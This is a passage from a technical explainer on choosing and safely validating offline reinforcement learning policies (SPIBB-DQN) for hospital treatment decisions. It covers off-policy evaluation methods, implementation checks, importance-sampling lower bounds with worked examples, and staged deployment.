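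Several methods avoid this. Tengyang Xie and Nan Jiang introduced BVFT, which compares candidate Q-functions in pairs, and *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extended it to evaluating a given policy. Miyaguchi (2022), in *Hyperparameter Selection Methods for Fitted Q-Evaluation with Error Guarantee*, derived four ways to choose FQE's settings with bounds on the error. The LSTD-Tournament method of Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, gives each candidate $Q_i$ the score

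$$\max_k \left| \frac{1}{n} \sum_{(s,a,r,s')} Q_k(s,a) \Big( Q_i(s,a) - r - \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q_i(s',a') \Big) \right|$$

and picks the lowest. The errors enter without squaring, so chance outcomes average out. Halving the error takes four times as much data in theory, compared with sixteen times for BVFT.

*Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, 2026) presents the newest method, which multiplies by the difference between two candidates instead of by $Q_k$ and subtracts a penalty that grows with that difference. On a simulated one-legged robot, its average error in a policy's value was 1.78, compared with 2.46 for the better version of LSTD-Tournament and 6.75 for squared error. Its error rose to 5.26 when the data covered the policies poorly. On a broader benchmark of 220 combinations of dataset and policy,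 the new method and LSTD-Tournament both had errors of about 0.6 times the gap between the best and worst policies, compared with 0.73 times for squared error.

An error of that size would hide any improvement a hospital could hope for. Thresholds for SPIBB-DQN may be easier to compare, because the benchmark includes policies far from the data and errors that all candidates share would cancel in a ranking. Still, Liu, Zhao and colleagues call validation on held-out data an open problem, and it remains open after the 2026 results. It seems best to use calibration to narrow the range to three or four thresholds, rank those by FQE, and choose the highest threshold when the estimates are close.

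### Checks that expose faults

Testing the extreme settings catches many simple programming errors. With a threshold of zero, the same random seed and the same batches, SPIBB-DQN must compute exactly the same targets as DQN; similar average scores are not enough. With an infinite threshold, it must return the baseline's probabilities in every state, and its Q-values should match the returns in the log. Deep-SPIBB with an acting budget of zero must reproduce the behaviour classifier.

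Checks at the two extreme thresholds miss faults that appear only at intermediate ones. For example, if the code looked up the bootstrapped set for the current state instead of the next one, the results at both extremes would still be correct, because the set is empty at one and complete at the other. A small tabular problem with exact counts catches this error, because SPIBB-DQN must match $\Pi_b$-SPIBB on it at every threshold.

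The policy should also stay similar when the engineer repeats the training. If different seeds on the same log produce policies that choose different doses for the same patients, the training is unstable. If the seeds agree but different samples of patients lead to different policies, the log is too small for the changes that the policy makes. Drawing patients with replacement inflates the counts, since a patient drawn three times counts as three similar cases. Repeatedly training on a random half of the patients avoids this, but it lowers the counts and makes the policy more cautious.

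### Many datasets, mean and CVaR

Researchers with a simulator can test the training method itself. They generate many logs with the same baseline, train on each, and report both the mean and the CVaR. If nine runs score 3 and one scores −1, the mean is 2.6 but the 10%-CVaR is −1. Where the tasks themselves vary, as in their random MDPs, Laroche and colleagues rescale each score to

$$\frac{\rho(\pi, M^*) - \rho(\pi_b, M^*)}{\rho(\pi^*, M^*) - \rho(\pi_b, M^*)},$$

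where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. The baseline then scores 0 and the optimum 1.

A single dataset can be badly misleading. DQN averaged 1.7 on the first helicopter dataset that Laroche and colleagues tried, but −0.5 over the twenty datasets in their main experiment. More seeds on the first dataset would not have revealed this, because every run would have trained on the same lucky flights. Rare failures also take many runs to measure. With 300 runs, the 1%-CVaR is the average of the three lowest scores, and Laroche and Tachet des Combes describe it as computationally heavy to estimate accurately.

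A hospital with only one log can build a rough simulator from it. *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (2026) does this with a nearest-neighbour model, but only to compare settings for an agent that will later learn online. The hospital could run its baseline in such a model to generate a hundred artificial logs, apply the whole procedure to each, including the choice of threshold, and count how often the resulting policy is worse than the baseline. This would test the procedure but not the final policy. It would also overstate how well distance-based pseudo-counts work, because similar patients respond alike in a nearest-neighbour model.

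### A final test on held-out patients

None of these steps gives a guarantee. High-confidence policy improvement, which Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh introduced in 2015, comes closer to one, and it works even if the pseudo-counts are bad. The hospital sets aside some patients' data before any training or tuning. Afterwards, it uses that data to compute a lower bound on the new policy's return and deploys the policy only if the bound exceeds the baseline's return.

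The estimate uses importance sampling. Each held-out patient's return $G_i$ gets a weight that reflects how much more likely the new policy was to make the same decisions:

$$X_i = G_i \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The average of the $X_i$ is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's return. The chance of a whole course of treatment is the product of the policy's probabilities and the patient's response probabilities. The response probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio. With $n$ patients, average $\bar X$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a lower bound at confidence $1-\delta$ is

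$$\bar X - t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}\, \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n},$$

where $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution.

Suppose there is one decision, and the protocol gives doses A and B with equal probability. The new policy always gives B. Of 200 held-out patients, 100 received A and 50 of them recovered, while 100 received B and 70 recovered. The baseline's recovery rate is therefore 0.60. Patients on A get a weight of 0 and patients on B a weight of 2, so the estimated recovery rate for the new policy is $2 \times 70/200 = 0.70$. The standard deviation of the weighted outcomes is 0.96, and the 95% lower bound is $0.70 - 1.65 \times 0.96/\sqrt{200} = 0.59$. The policy fails the test because this bound is below 0.60, even though its estimated recovery rate is ten percentage points higher than the baseline's. The next table also gives the result for 1,000 patients with the same proportions, and a stricter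 bound based on Bernstein's inequality.

| Held-out patients | Estimate | t-test bound | Bernstein bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.70 | 0.588 | 0.430 |
| 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.650 | 0.601 |

The t-test bound is approximate because it assumes that the average follows a normal distribution. The Bernstein bound holds for any distribution of weighted returns between 0 and a known maximum (2 in this example), but Laroche and colleagues found it too conservative in practice. A third option is to resample the patients to estimate the distribution of the average, but they found this too slow for their benchmark.

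Comparing the policies patient by patient makes better use of the same data. If $w_i$ is patient $i$'s weight, the average of $(w_i - 1)G_i$ estimates the gain over the baseline. For the 200 patients, this average is 0.10 with a 95% lower bound of 0.01, so the policy passes. The bound also includes the uncertainty in the baseline's recovery rate, which the comparison with 0.60 left out.

The main limit is the number of decisions. If the new policy made the same change at ten successive decisions, only one patient in 1,024 would have a weight above zero. Laroche and colleagues cite a proof that such methods need exponentially more data as the task gets longer. Baseline bootstrapping helps because the ratio is exactly 1 wherever the policy copies the baseline. If the policy changes three decisions out of twenty, one patient in eight still has a weight above zero. Mixing the new policy with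 the baseline also helps, but gives up part of the gain. In the example, a half-and-half mixture has weights of 0.5 and 1.5 per decision, and over ten decisions the average squared weight falls from 1,024 to about 9.

Long tasks also make the t-test unreliable. Suppose the hospital scores a death as −1 and survival as 0, and no held-out patient received the treatments the new policy would choose. Every weighted return is then 0, the best possible score, with no apparent variation, so the policy passes the test. The worst possible return should therefore be zero, with higher numbers for better outcomes.

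Laroche and colleagues tested a version of this method in their grid experiments. They trained a policy, mixed it with the baseline in steps of 10%, and returned the mixture with the highest lower bound. They got the best compromise between average and worst-run performance at $\delta = 0.9$, a confidence of only 10%. At that level, the formula adds to the estimate instead of subtracting from it, so the result is weak evidence of how the test performs at 95%.

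The test also uses up data, because setting half of the patients aside halves the pseudo-counts. A dose with eight similar patients then falls below a threshold of 5. The hospital can use the held-out patients for only one test unless it divides $\delta$ by the number of policies tested. Without this correction, if it tested twenty policies that were no better than the baseline, each at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one passed could be as high as 64%. The weights also require the baseline's true probabilities, and the test is invalid if doctors acted on information missing from the log.

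### Staged deployment and new data

If a policy passes, the software can first record its recommendations while doctors continue to follow the protocol. This shows how often the policy and the protocol differ and how many new patients fall outside the data. The hospital can then randomly assign a small share of patients to the new policy. To detect a rise in recovery from 60% to 70% with 80% probability, at the same one-sided 5% level, it would need about 280 patients in each group.

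If two or three candidate thresholds remain, a bandit algorithm can assign more patients to whichever policy is doing better, as in the tuning procedure of *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same limited number of trials both to compare policies and to train them further. But further training changes the policy, so each new version would need its own test.

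Deployment can also provide data that the log lacked. The software can list the states where the policy copied the baseline although another dose had a higher estimated value, and rank them by how many patients they affect. If the protocol gives such a dose to 2% of similar patients, collecting five new cases takes about 250 patients, but it takes only about 50 if doctors agree that the dose is acceptable and give it to 10%. For repeated rounds of data collection, Laroche and colleagues suggest that $\Pi_b$-SPIBB may be preferable to its looser variant, because the variant may drop an uncertain dose and never learn more about it.
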